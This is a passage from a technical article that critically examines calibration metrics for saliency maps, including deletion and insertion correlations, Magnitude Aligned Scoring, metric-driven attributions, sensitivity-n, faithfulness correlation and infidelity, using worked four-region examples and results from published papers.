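Programming DC directly from the paper requires care with the indices. Gomez and colleagues define c_k as the score after the k-th masking, as in the steps above, but they print the drop as v_k = c_k − c_(k+1). Read literally, v_1 is the drop from the first masking to the second, so the formula pairs the effect of masking the second region with the saliency value of the first. The effect of the first region is never used, because the list of scores doesn't include the untouched image, and the saliency value of the last region isn't paired with any drop.

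In the four-region example, the slip is hard to notice. The proportional map gets 0.999 instead of 1.00, and the flattened map gets 0.98 instead of 0.94. But suppose the effects are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 and the saliency values are identical to them. The printed formula then compares saliency values of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 with drops of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and gives this perfect map a DC of 0.50.

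This is probably an error in the notation, not the method. The embryo study prints the same indices, but it also describes DC as the correlation between a pixel's saliency and its impact on the class score, which requires pairing each region's saliency with that region's own drop in score. The documentation of the accompanying package, *saliency maps metrics* on PyPI, does not state how the code pairs the two lists. Published values are therefore safest to compare when the code is available and the pairing is known.

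The package also lets users mask several pixels between runs of the model for maps finer than 14 by 14, because a map of 56 by 56 values would otherwise need about 3,000 runs. The pixels in a batch then share a single score change, so the correlation can't test the proportions among them. With only two batches, DC is 1 or −1 for almost any map, because two points always lie on a straight line.

### When the two correlations disagree

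Gomez and colleagues computed both correlations for the Score-CAM map that they sharpened with a softmax. The areas stayed at 0.012 for deletion and 0.52 for insertion throughout, but the correlations changed:

| Version of the map | DC | IC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.187 | 0.22 |
| Softmax, coefficient 2 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, coefficient 4 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Softmax, coefficient 8 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

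So DC and IC do respond to magnitudes, as Gomez and colleagues intended. But here the sharpest version is the best calibrated according to DC and the worst according to IC.

The definition of calibration refers to a region's impact on the class score without specifying what else is visible. DC measures a region's effect after all the more salient regions have been removed, whereas IC measures it while they are all visible, usually with a different baseline. The two correlations can therefore compare the same saliency value with quite different effects.

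Deletion correlation (DC) and insertion correlation (IC) can disagree simply because the score is a probability instead of a logit. For example, a classifier has two classes, with the logit of the second fixed at 0, and three regions of the image add 3, 2 and 1 to the "sheep" logit. A saliency map with the values 3, 2 and 1 matches these contributions exactly, so both correlations are 1.00 when the score is the logit. When the score is the probability, masking the regions in that order lowers it by 0.04, 0.22 and 0.23, and DC is −0.89. Revealing the regions in the same order raises it by 0.45, 0.04 and 0.004, and IC is 0.90.

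This matters in practice because Sarpong and Commey define attributions in terms of the logit, while the package on PyPI requires softmax class scores, so a map that is perfect in logits can get a strongly negative DC. The softmax can't fully explain the results on real networks, though, because in the benchmark by Gomez and colleagues, IC was mostly near zero and DC was higher, the opposite of the pattern in this small example.

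### What a high correlation leaves open

Even when the units match and the regions don't interact, DC tests a weaker property than the definition describes. The definition requires saliency values to be proportional to the measured drops, but a DC of 1 only shows that the relationship is linear. DC stays the same if every saliency value s becomes a·s + b, where a is positive. Subtracting the average, a·s̄ + b, removes b and leaves every difference multiplied by a, which then cancels between the numerator and denominator. DC therefore can't detect a constant added to every saliency value.

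This is why the shifted map has a DC of 1.00 despite its wrong ratios. Adding 100 to the proportional map instead of 1 would give 101, 100.5, 100.3 and 100.2. The regions would look almost equal on a colour scale that starts at zero, and the DC would still be 1.00.

This weakness matters because added constants are common. RISE adds the constant in the shifted map, and rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 subtracts a constant. In the example, rescaling turns both the proportional map and the shifted map into the same map, with values 1.0, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. DC is 1.00 for both maps before and after rescaling, so it doesn't show that rescaling made the correct proportional map incorrect.

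A high value below 1 is also hard to interpret. The proportional map sharpened by a softmax with a coefficient of 10 and the flattened map both have a DC of 0.94, although the first greatly exaggerates the differences and the second nearly erases them. In both cases the large effect of A dominates the sum, so a map that puts A well above the average has a high DC.

A low DC can be just as misleading. Suppose the four effects are 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, and the saliency values are 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Every value is within 0.02 of the effect, so the map would be fine for most purposes. But its DC is −1, because the correlation depends only on the differences from the average, and those are reversed. If all the effects and all the saliency values are equal, the map is perfectly calibrated but its DC is undefined, since the formula divides zero by zero.

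If the formula left out the two averages, added constants would change the result. The formula would then be the cosine similarity, Σ s_k·v_k / √(Σ s_k² × Σ v_k²), which equals 1 only when the map is proportional to the drops. It is 1.00 for the proportional map, 0.91 for the flattened map, 0.90 for the peaked map and 0.94 for the shifted map. These values are close together, so cosine similarity is not very sensitive either, but it does separate the shifted map from the proportional one. Another option is to fit a straight line to the plot of saliency values against drops and report where it crosses the saliency axis, which is at zero for a proportional map.

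### Comparing values across images

The factor a in s_i = a·v_i must be the same for all regions of one image, but it can differ between images. Values in different maps are therefore not necessarily comparable, even if each map satisfies the equation.

Suppose a second photograph has effects of 0.05, 0.025, 0.015 and 0.01, a tenth of those in the first, but its map has the same values of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both maps are perfectly calibrated and have a DC of 1.00. But a value of 1.0 stands for a drop of 0.50 in the first photograph and 0.05 in the second. The correlation across all eight regions is therefore only 0.54.

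Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 makes this worse, because the top region then always has a value of 1, however little it matters. A doctor comparing rescaled maps of two scans can't conclude that the network relied equally on the brightest area in each. The same is true of maps for two classes in one photograph. Averaging maps over a dataset at best gives every image equal influence, and at worst lets the images with the largest arbitrary scale dominate.

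Averaging DC over many images doesn't help, since each DC is computed from a single map and doesn't depend on that map's scale. Comparing values across images requires either equality in score units or a constant a that is known to be the same for all the images. Even then, the comparison makes sense only if the same kind of class score and baseline is used for every image.

### Changes that each measure ignores

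Each measure fails to detect some changes to a saliency map. Deletion and insertion AUC stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the saliency scores. Deletion correlation (DC) and insertion correlation (IC) stay the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number or increased or decreased by the same amount.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) penalises the gap between the share of saliency used and the share of class score lost or gained. Doubling every saliency value leaves each region's share of the total unchanged, but adding 1 to every value changes the shares, so an added constant affects MAS but not DC. Infidelity compares predicted and actual score changes in the same units, so even doubling a map changes the result, unless the software rescales the map first. Sparsity is the maximum of the rescaled map divided by its mean. It doesn't depend on scale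 or added constants, because the rescaling removes both, or on the location of the values, because it is calculated without the model.

In the table, "can change" means that the measure changes for some maps, though not necessarily for all.

| Change to the saliency values | DAUC and IAUC | DC and IC | MAS | Infidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same positive number | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged |
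| Add the same number to all | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Apply another strictly increasing function, such as squaring positive values | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Exchange the values of two regions | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |

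## Magnitude Aligned Scoring: a penalty for misplaced magnitude

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) introduced Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which adds a penalty for misplaced magnitude to the deletion and insertion AUCs. Unlike those AUCs and the two correlations, the MAS score can change when every value in a saliency map rises by the same amount.

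Walker and colleagues want saliency values to be proportional to effects. They call this property proportional sensitivity, and it is the same requirement as calibration. They argue that a good metric's score should stay the same when saliency values are multiplied by a constant but change when a constant is added to them. Their experiments compare MAS with the deletion and insertion AUCs and two related curves, but not with DC and IC, which Gomez and colleagues had proposed two years earlier.

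### Two curves and the gap between them

MAS masks or reveals regions in saliency order, exactly as the AUCs do, and follows two curves along the way.

The model response, MR, is the class probability at each step, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. During insertion it may only rise, and during deletion it may only fall. The density response, DR, is the share of the map's total saliency that belongs to the regions revealed so far:

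DR_k = (|s_1| + … + |s_k|) / (|s_1| + … + |s_n|).

For deletion, DR is the share that remains, which is 1 minus this value. The alignment penalty at each step is the distance between the curves, |MR_k − DR_k|. MAS insertion is the area under MR minus the penalty, and higher is better. MAS deletion is the area under MR plus the penalty, and lower is better. Walker and colleagues also recommend a difference score, insertion minus deletion, which is low when a map does well on one test and badly on the other.

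It helps to work out what the insertion score is at a single step. If the density response is the smaller of the two, the penalty is MR − DR, and the score is

MR − (MR − DR) = DR.

If the density response is the larger, the penalty is DR − MR, and the score is

MR − (DR − MR) = 2·MR − DR.

When the map has used a smaller share of its saliency than the model has regained of its score, the step's score equals the density response (DR), so a higher class probability at that step would not raise it. When the map has used a larger share, the step's score is the model response (MR) minus the excess. The score reaches zero when DR is twice MR, and because the software clips negative values, a larger excess at that step does not lower the score further.

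### The four example maps under MAS

In the four-region example, the model response during insertion is 0, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00 for every map. The density responses differ:

| Map | DR after A | DR after A, B | DR after A, B, C | MAS insertion | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Flattened | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Peaked | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
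| Shifted | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The flattened map lags behind the model at every step, so its score is its density response throughout, and the trapezoid rule gives

0.25 × (0/2 + 0.294 + 0.559 + 0.794 + 1/2) = 0.54.

The peaked map is ahead of the model at every step, so the other formula applies. After region A, for example, the score is 2 × 0.50 − 0.862 = 0.138. The area is

0.25 × (0/2 + 0.138 + 0.552 + 0.809 + 1/2) = 0.50.

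The proportional map receives no penalty and keeps its full insertion AUC. The difference score is 0.325 for the proportional map, 0.11 for the shifted map, 0.07 for the flattened map and about zero for the peaked map. MAS therefore distinguishes the shifted map from the proportional one, while DC was 1.00 for both.

(The printed formulas add up all the steps and divide by N, instead of using the trapezoid rule. With 224 steps, this raises the insertion area by about 0.002. With four it would raise it by 0.125. *Tracing the Evidence* and Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, both use trapezoids.)

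A penalty of zero is a stricter condition than a DC of 1. It requires the two shares to match at every step, so the regions' values must be proportional to their measured effects.

For some networks, no saliency map can avoid the penalty. Regions are added in descending order of saliency, so each step in the density response is no larger than the one before, but the class score can rise by larger steps later. In the photograph where the model needs both sheep, the whole class score returns when the second sheep is added. The top-ranked sheep must have at least half the saliency, so every possible map is penalized.

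### Added constants and added noise

Walker and colleagues measured how much damaging a map changes each metric. They tested ResNet-101 and ViT-Base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches, on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs. For each image they made three maps, using plain gradients, guided backpropagation and left integrated gradients (LIG), a variant of integrated gradients that adds up gradients only over the early part of the path. They then added 5, 10, 25 or 50% of the map's maximum to every pixel, and calculated the change as the distance between the average curves before and after the damage, divided by the original area.

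The deletion and insertion AUCs and the two related curves scored exactly 0 in every setting, while the three versions of MAS scored between 20.2 and 27.5, presumably in per cent. The zeros follow from the algebra, so the useful result is the size of the MAS scores. They are large because a constant is added to every pixel. If a map's average value is 5% of its maximum, adding 5% of the maximum to every pixel doubles the total saliency, and half of the new total is spread evenly over the picture.

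Walker and colleagues also try to prove that MAS always reacts to an added constant. They show that the density response changes and conclude that the score must change too, which doesn't quite follow. Take two regions with effects of 0.8 and 0.2. A map with values 1 and 0 gives the first region 100% of the saliency, 20 points too much. Adding 2 to both values gives 3 and 2, so the first region now has 60%, 20 points too little. Both maps get a MAS insertion score of 0.55. An exact tie like this must be rare over hundreds of steps, so the claim still holds in practice.

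The noise test added random amounts between zero and at most 3% of the maximum. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, insertion AUC and MAS insertion moved by nearly the same amount (14.2 and 14.7). The gap was much wider on the aerial photographs, where insertion AUC moved by 1.5 and MAS insertion by 11.6 with ResNet-101, and by 3.8 and 18.2 with ViT-Base. Each version of MAS moved more than the AUC it extends in all four settings, though the difference was very small for deletion on ImageNet with ViT-Base (4.0 against 3.9).

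The noise test overlaps with the offset test. Noise that is never negative has a positive average, so it adds a constant as well as scrambling the order. Some of the extra movement in MAS probably comes from that constant. The test also records only how far a score moves, not whether it moves in the right direction. However, Walker and colleagues report that MAS lowered the rating of the damaged maps, while the older metrics sometimes raised it.

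### Agreement across images and baselines

If one attribution method is better than another, a metric should say so on most images. Walker and colleagues checked this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between judges. Each image acts as a judge that ranks the same three methods by their scores. Alpha is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when all the judges agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It can be negative if they disagree systematically. Suppose one image ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. The squared differences between the two ranks of each method are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six ranks, regardless of method, is 1.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58.

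Walker and colleagues used 5,000 images and found these values:

| Data and network | Insertion AUC | MAS insertion | Deletion AUC | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.479 | 0.634 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 0.128 | 0.491 | 0.330 | 0.669 |
| RESISC45, ResNet-101 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.497 |
| RESISC45, ViT-Base | 0.056 | 0.259 | 0.117 | 0.500 |

MAS is clearly the more consistent metric. On the aerial photographs, insertion AUC is close to chance, so it is a poor basis for choosing a method. MAS insertion isn't good there either.

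But the choice of maps made consistency easy to achieve. Walker and colleagues picked methods whose maps look very different, arguing that no metric could reliably rank similar ones. With ResNet-101 these were plain gradients, LIG and guided backpropagation, whose maps differ conspicuously in speckle. With ViT-Base, one of the three maps was random. A metric that measured only the speckle, and never ran the model, would probably rank the ResNet-101 maps in the same order on nearly every image and get an alpha close to 1. So a high alpha doesn't show that the order is correct. The best method may also vary from image to image, in which case a perfect metric would have a low alpha.

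In the baseline test, Walker and colleagues replaced the usual blurred or black baseline with random values or the dataset average, then computed the rank correlation between each metric's rankings of the maps before and after the change. MAS had a higher correlation than the corresponding AUC in all 24 comparisons. With random values on ImageNet and ResNet-101, the correlation for insertion was 0.55 with MAS and 0.50 with AUC, and for deletion it was 0.68 with MAS and 0.37 with AUC.

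Part of this stability follows from how the score is defined. The density response depends only on the map, so changing the baseline doesn't affect it. At every insertion step where the map lags behind the model under both baselines, the score equals the density response and therefore stays the same. A metric can become less dependent on the baseline by becoming less dependent on the model, and these results don't show how much of the gain is due to that.

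### One number for two kinds of mistake

MAS puts errors of order and errors of magnitude on one scale. Suppose a fifth map of the four-region example has the right set of values but swaps the top two, giving B 1.0 and A 0.5, so that it ranks the wrong region first. Its model response is 0.25, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00, and its density response is 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. Its MAS insertion is 0.54, the same as that of the flattened map, which ranks every region correctly.

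The fifth map would mislead a reader who wants to know which region matters most, while the flattened map would serve that reader well. Reporting the two parts of the score separately distinguishes the maps. The fifth map has an insertion AUC of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.06, while the flattened map has 0.66 and 0.13. Computing MAS already produces both numbers, so there is little reason to publish only their combination.

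### Regions that lower the class score

Forcing the model response to rise throughout insertion lets it match the density response perfectly, since a running total of saliency can never fall. However, the curve then no longer shows regions that count against the class.

Suppose the class score is 0 for a blurred image, 0.50 once region A is visible, 1.00 once B is visible as well, and 0.80 once C is added, so C lowers the score by 0.20. MAS replaces the last value with the highest one so far, so C appears to have no effect. The density response adds to the problem because it uses absolute values. A map with values of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2 matches all three effects, yet MAS treats 17% of its saliency as misplaced on C and gives it an insertion score of 0.58, compared with 0.67 for a map that leaves C at zero.

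This matters little for Grad-CAM, whose maps contain no negative values, but for signed methods such as integrated gradients, MAS can penalise a map for information that calibration requires.

### Guided backpropagation and the warplane

Walker and colleagues motivate the penalty with a photograph of a warplane. Guided backpropagation produced a sharp map of it, and LIG produced a similar map with heavy speckle around the plane. LIG had a slightly higher insertion AUC, 0.992 against 0.975 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting the alignment penalty, 0.183 for LIG and 0.067 for guided backpropagation, reversed the order, with scores of 0.809 and 0.908. Walker and colleagues treat this as the correct result because the maps look nearly the same apart from the noise.

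There is good reason to doubt that guided backpropagation should win. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, until no learned weights remained. They made new maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same on every network and dataset they tried. The guided backpropagation maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

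Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and similarly found that all those that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation react to random weights. Guided backpropagation does modify the gradients, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it essentially an edge detector. The textbook treats the random-weight test as a minimum that any explanation method should pass.

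On ResNet-101, MAS consistently ranked guided backpropagation first, LIG second and plain gradients last. Guided backpropagation fails the test of Adebayo and colleagues, which plain gradients pass.

The objection isn't decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task confounds the weight test, and describes tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well in a modified version of the test. Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether a method depends on the model, while MAS scores one map of one image. If a network recognises warplanes by their outline, an edge map may fit its behaviour well, even though the method would have drawn the same outline for any network. So guided backpropagation may deserve its score on this photograph. But the example can't validate the metric, because Walker and colleagues judged the right answer by eye, which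 Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable.

The warplane numbers also show that the score can depend very little on the model. An insertion AUC of 0.992 means the class score returned to near its final value almost as soon as the test began. With the model response close to 1 at nearly every step, the density response is nearly always the smaller of the two, so MAS insertion is close to the area under the density response. That area measures how concentrated the map is, so in such cases a clean map scores higher than a speckled one almost automatically.

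This is partly defensible. If a handful of pixels restores the whole score, saliency elsewhere is misplaced by the insertion test's standard. But a probability near 1 can hardly rise further, so later pixels would appear to contribute nothing even if they carried more evidence for the class.

### Maps built to score well

In *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) asked why nobody uses the metrics to produce the maps. Their method, MDA, does so in two stages.

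To find the order, it starts from a blurred image and repeatedly reveals the patch that raises the class probability most, until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. On ViT-Base, this took 48 of the 196 patches on average. To rank the remaining patches, it starts from a black image, repeatedly reveals the patch that leaves the probability lowest, and then reverses the resulting order.

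To find the magnitudes, MDA averages the insertion curve with the deletion curve turned upside down, and gives each patch a value equal to the step it causes in that average. This can change the order of the patches. If the curve goes 0, 3, 3, 4, the steps are 3, 0 and 1, so the third patch gets a higher value than the second. MDA therefore first fits the closest curve whose steps never grow, and adds a small correction to break ties.

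On 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base, the results against the best of seven other methods were:

| Metric | MDA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.856 | 0.761 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.232 | 0.196 |
| MAS insertion (higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.649 |
| MAS deletion (lower is better) | 0.279 | 0.312 |

MDA optimises these metrics, so its good scores in the table are weak evidence that its maps are better explanations. Walker, Jha and Ewetz acknowledge this and point to a comparison with object outlines, which MDA doesn't optimise and where it also leads on most measures. However, they chose a setting of MDA to suit that comparison, and agreement with outlines is an unreliable sign of faithfulness.

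A smaller experiment on 100 images reveals more about MAS. When MDA optimised only for insertion, its MAS insertion score rose to 0.875, but its MAS deletion score was a poor 0.649. When it optimised only for deletion, it scored 0.581 on insertion and 0.216 on deletion. Proportions that fit the network almost perfectly under one masking procedure can be badly wrong under the other.

The penalty can alter a ranking considerably. Among the seven other methods on ViT-Base, Transformer Input Sampling ranked first by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC but sixth by the MAS difference, while Grad-CAM moved from sixth to second.

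Walker, Jha and Ewetz also observe that MAS encourages sparse maps, which mark only the minimum that the model needs. In the photograph of two sheep, the sheep are interchangeable because revealing either one restores the whole class score. A map that gives one sheep all the saliency therefore gets a MAS insertion of 0.75, while a map that treats the two equally gets 0.50.

MDA has a dense setting for users who want to see everything relevant, which gives each important patch a value based on its rank. On 100 images with ViT-Base, this setting reduced the MAS difference from 0.472 to 0.235. The plain difference between the AUCs also fell, from 0.605 to 0.462, probably because stretching the patch values over the pixels changes the order of the pixels.

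### From pixels to words

For a language model that accepts images, a saliency map must also weigh image patches against the words of a question. VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, masks the image, the text, and then both, and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting drop in the response's likelihood between image and text. It then multiplies all the image values in the map by one factor, so that the image and text totals have the same ratio as their contributions.

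The paper scores VTRACE with both the AUCs and MAS on six sets of visual reasoning questions. When image patches and words are ranked together, VTRACE's insertion AUC is 7.1% higher than the strongest alternative's, and its MAS insertion score is 18.4% higher. Its deletion AUC is 18.0% lower, and its MAS deletion score is 29.6% lower. Larger gains on MAS would be expected from a method that adjusts magnitudes, but they can't all come from the rescaling. When only image patches are ranked, the rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so each patch's share of the saliency stays the same. VTRACE still improves MAS insertion by 9.9% in that case, and insertion AUC by 6.8%.

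These tests mask or restore tokens in at most 20 groups, so the penalty compares saliency with likelihood only at the boundaries between groups. In a group of nine patches, VTRACE could give nearly all the saliency to one patch or divide it equally, and MAS would be the same as long as each group kept the same members and total saliency.

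## Testing saliency values on groups and pairs of features

Deletion and insertion AUC, the two correlations (DC and IC) and MAS mask or reveal regions in order of saliency, so they measure each region's effect with only one set of other regions masked. Several older measures choose what to alter without using the map. They mask single features or random groups of features, or shift a feature's value slightly. Many of them work on any kind of input, so a "feature" here can be a region of an image, a pixel, a word or a column in a table.

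### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high values to the empty centre of the digit, but occlusion, which masks one pixel at a time and uses the change in the class score as that pixel's value, did not. When they removed pixels in the order of each map, the occlusion order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the centre matters much, but many of them together do.

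This led them to define a property for groups. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group S of n features,

Σ_{i in S} s_i = f(x) − f(x with S masked),

where f is the class score and x is the input. With n = 1, the property requires each saliency value to equal the effect of masking that feature alone, and occlusion satisfies it by construction. With n equal to the total number of features, it is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies.

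In the four-region example, a map with the values 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 satisfies sensitivity-n for every n because the effects add up. This rarely happens in real networks, because one number per feature can't describe effects that depend on combinations of features. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they study all satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

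They therefore measured how closely each method approaches the property:

1. Choose a group size n and draw 100 random groups of n features.
2. Add up the saliency values in each group.
3. Set the features in the group to zero, run the model and record the change in the score.
4. Calculate the linear correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 changes.

They repeated this for group sizes from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs from each dataset. In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better suited to large groups. On a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations at almost every group size, which suggests that this network treated each word almost independently.

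A map can match the effects of single features well and the effects of large groups badly, so a claim that a map is calibrated is incomplete without the group size. Sensitivity-n requires the sum of a group's saliency values to equal the change in the model's output when the group is removed, but a correlation only measures how closely the two quantities follow a rising straight line.

### The faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation

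Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used a correlation over single features to evaluate a network that produces its own explanations. In its simplest form, the network's output is the sum θ_1·h_1 + … + θ_k·h_k, where h_i is the degree to which concept i is present in the input and θ_i is the relevance of that concept for this particular input. To test the relevance scores, they removed features, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the scores. Libraries and later papers call this the faithfulness estimate:

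faithfulness estimate = corr over i of (s_i, f(x) − f(x with i masked)).

"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" removes features one at a time and measures the correlation between their relevance scores and the resulting drops in predicted probability. The paper applies this test to LIME and SHAP as well as to its own network. The test has the same form as the correlation of Ancona and colleagues with n = 1, where n is the number of features removed together.

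Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, returned to groups. Their faithfulness correlation is

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of (Σ_{i in S} s_i, f(x) − f(x with S masked)),

where every group S has the same size. They state explicitly that the change in output should be proportional to the sum of the saliency values. In their experiments they fix the size, sample random groups, and warn that the sample may give an inaccurate estimate. The measure is still in use. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe it under the name "fidelity", with changes in the logit as the effects, and say that authors fix the group size for simplicity.

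Fixing the size has a cost, which the shifted map shows. There are six ways to choose two of the four regions:

| Group | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in class score | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Sum of values in the shifted map | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Each sum is twice the drop plus 2, so the correlation is 1.00. The constant error in the shifted map adds 1 per region. Every group contains two regions, so the error adds 2 to every sum, which does not change the correlation.

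When effects add up, the correlation is the same for groups of any fixed size as for single regions (except when masking everything, which leaves only one group). The flattened map gets 0.94 and the peaked map 0.96 for groups of one, two or three regions, the same as their DC values. Larger groups provide new information only when regions interact.

Mixing group sizes would fix the problem with the constant, because it adds nothing to an empty group and 4 to the group of all four regions, so it no longer cancels. Over all 16 possible groups, the correlation is 1.00 for the proportional map, 0.94 for the shifted map, 0.91 for the flattened map and 0.90 for the peaked map. These correlations equal the cosine similarities between the saliency values and the effects, as they always do for an additive model when every group counts equally. Ancona and colleagues plot a separate correlation for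 each group size, so their correlations can't reveal an added constant even though they cover the full range of sizes.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error. The saliency map serves as a prediction of how the class score will change when the input changes, and infidelity measures how wrong the prediction is:

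infidelity = E[(Σ_i I_i·s_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

I is the change subtracted from the input, with one number I_i per feature, and E is the average over many draws of I. For each change, the predicted drop in the model's score is the sum of each saliency value times the change in its feature. Running the model on the changed input gives the actual drop. The metric is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better. Yeh and colleagues averaged over 1,000 changes per image.

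They chose squared error partly because it is easier to optimise than a correlation. They also wanted to allow changes other than setting features to one fixed baseline. The change can replace the whole image with a baseline, replace a random group of features, or add noise to the baseline. For photographs they prefer removing squares of neighbouring pixels, because most of the information in scattered single pixels is also in the pixels around them.

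In the four-region example, let each change mask one region, and write it as 1 for the masked region and 0 for the others. The map's prediction is then simply the value of the masked region. Averaged over the four regions, the infidelity of the proportional map is

((1.0 − 0.50)² + (0.5 − 0.25)² + (0.3 − 0.15)² + (0.2 − 0.10)²) / 4 = 0.086.

This is a poor score for a map with the right proportions. A blank map, with zero everywhere, also gets 0.086, because the proportional map overestimates each effect by exactly as much as the blank map underestimates it. The peaked map does better, with 0.073.

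The cause is the scale of the map. Yeh and colleagues correct for it in their experiments with what they call optimal scaling. Before computing infidelity, they multiply the map by the factor that best fits its predicted changes to the actual ones. If p is the predicted change and a is the actual change, the least-squares factor is Σ p·a / Σ p². For the proportional map, this factor is 0.5, and scaling by it reduces the infidelity to zero.

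For the shifted map, the best factor is 0.18, which turns the values into 0.36, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.22. These still underestimate A and overestimate D because no single factor can remove an added constant.

| Map | Correlation, groups of one size | Correlation, all 16 groups | Infidelity | Infidelity after best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Shifted | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.586 | 0.010 |
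| Flattened | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.364 | 0.015 |
| Peaked | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

Infidelity without rescaling tests whether the values equal the effects in score units, and infidelity with rescaling tests whether they are proportional to the effects. Readers can't properly interpret a published value unless the paper states which version it used. The software also needs to restrict the rescaling factor to positive numbers. Otherwise, a perfectly proportional map with every sign reversed gets a negative factor and still receives a perfect score.

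The rescaled values look small because they are squared differences between scores below 1, so it helps to compare them with the blank map's error of 0.086. After rescaling, the shifted map's error is 12% of that, the flattened map's 17% and the peaked map's 19%.

### The best map depends on the change

No saliency map has the lowest infidelity for every kind of change. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for a different one:

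- If the only change replaces the whole input with a baseline, every complete map is optimal, even one that ranks the regions in reverse.
- If each change masks one feature, occlusion is optimal.
- If each change shifts one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient is optimal.
- If the changes mask groups of features with particular weights for each group size, Shapley values are optimal.

(For occlusion, Shapley values and complete maps, this holds after multiplying the optimal values by the input, or by its difference from the baseline.)

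Saliency values can differ widely for the photograph in which either of two sheep is enough for a class score of 1. If the changes mask one sheep at a time, the score stays the same, so the best map gives each sheep a value of 0. The Shapley value of each is 0.5. If the changes mask the left sheep, the right sheep or both, with equal probability, the best map gives each sheep one third. Its infidelity is still 0.11, so an infidelity above zero can come from the model rather than from a fault in the map.

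Yeh and colleagues also tested whether infidelity agrees with people. They trained two networks on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations from four methods and judged which half the network had used:

| Method | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
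| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgement, but the evidence is weaker than the order of the methods suggests. Each person judged each method on the two networks, giving 32 answers per method, so the gaps between 47, 50 and 53% are one answer each. Only the last method did better than guessing, which gives 50%, and it had minimised infidelity for changes that mask exactly the left half or the right half, the same distinction that people had to make. The experiment shows that a map fitted to the question people are asked can help them answer it. It provides little evidence about proportions within either half, because those changes test only the total for each half.

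### Were DC and IC the first calibration metrics?

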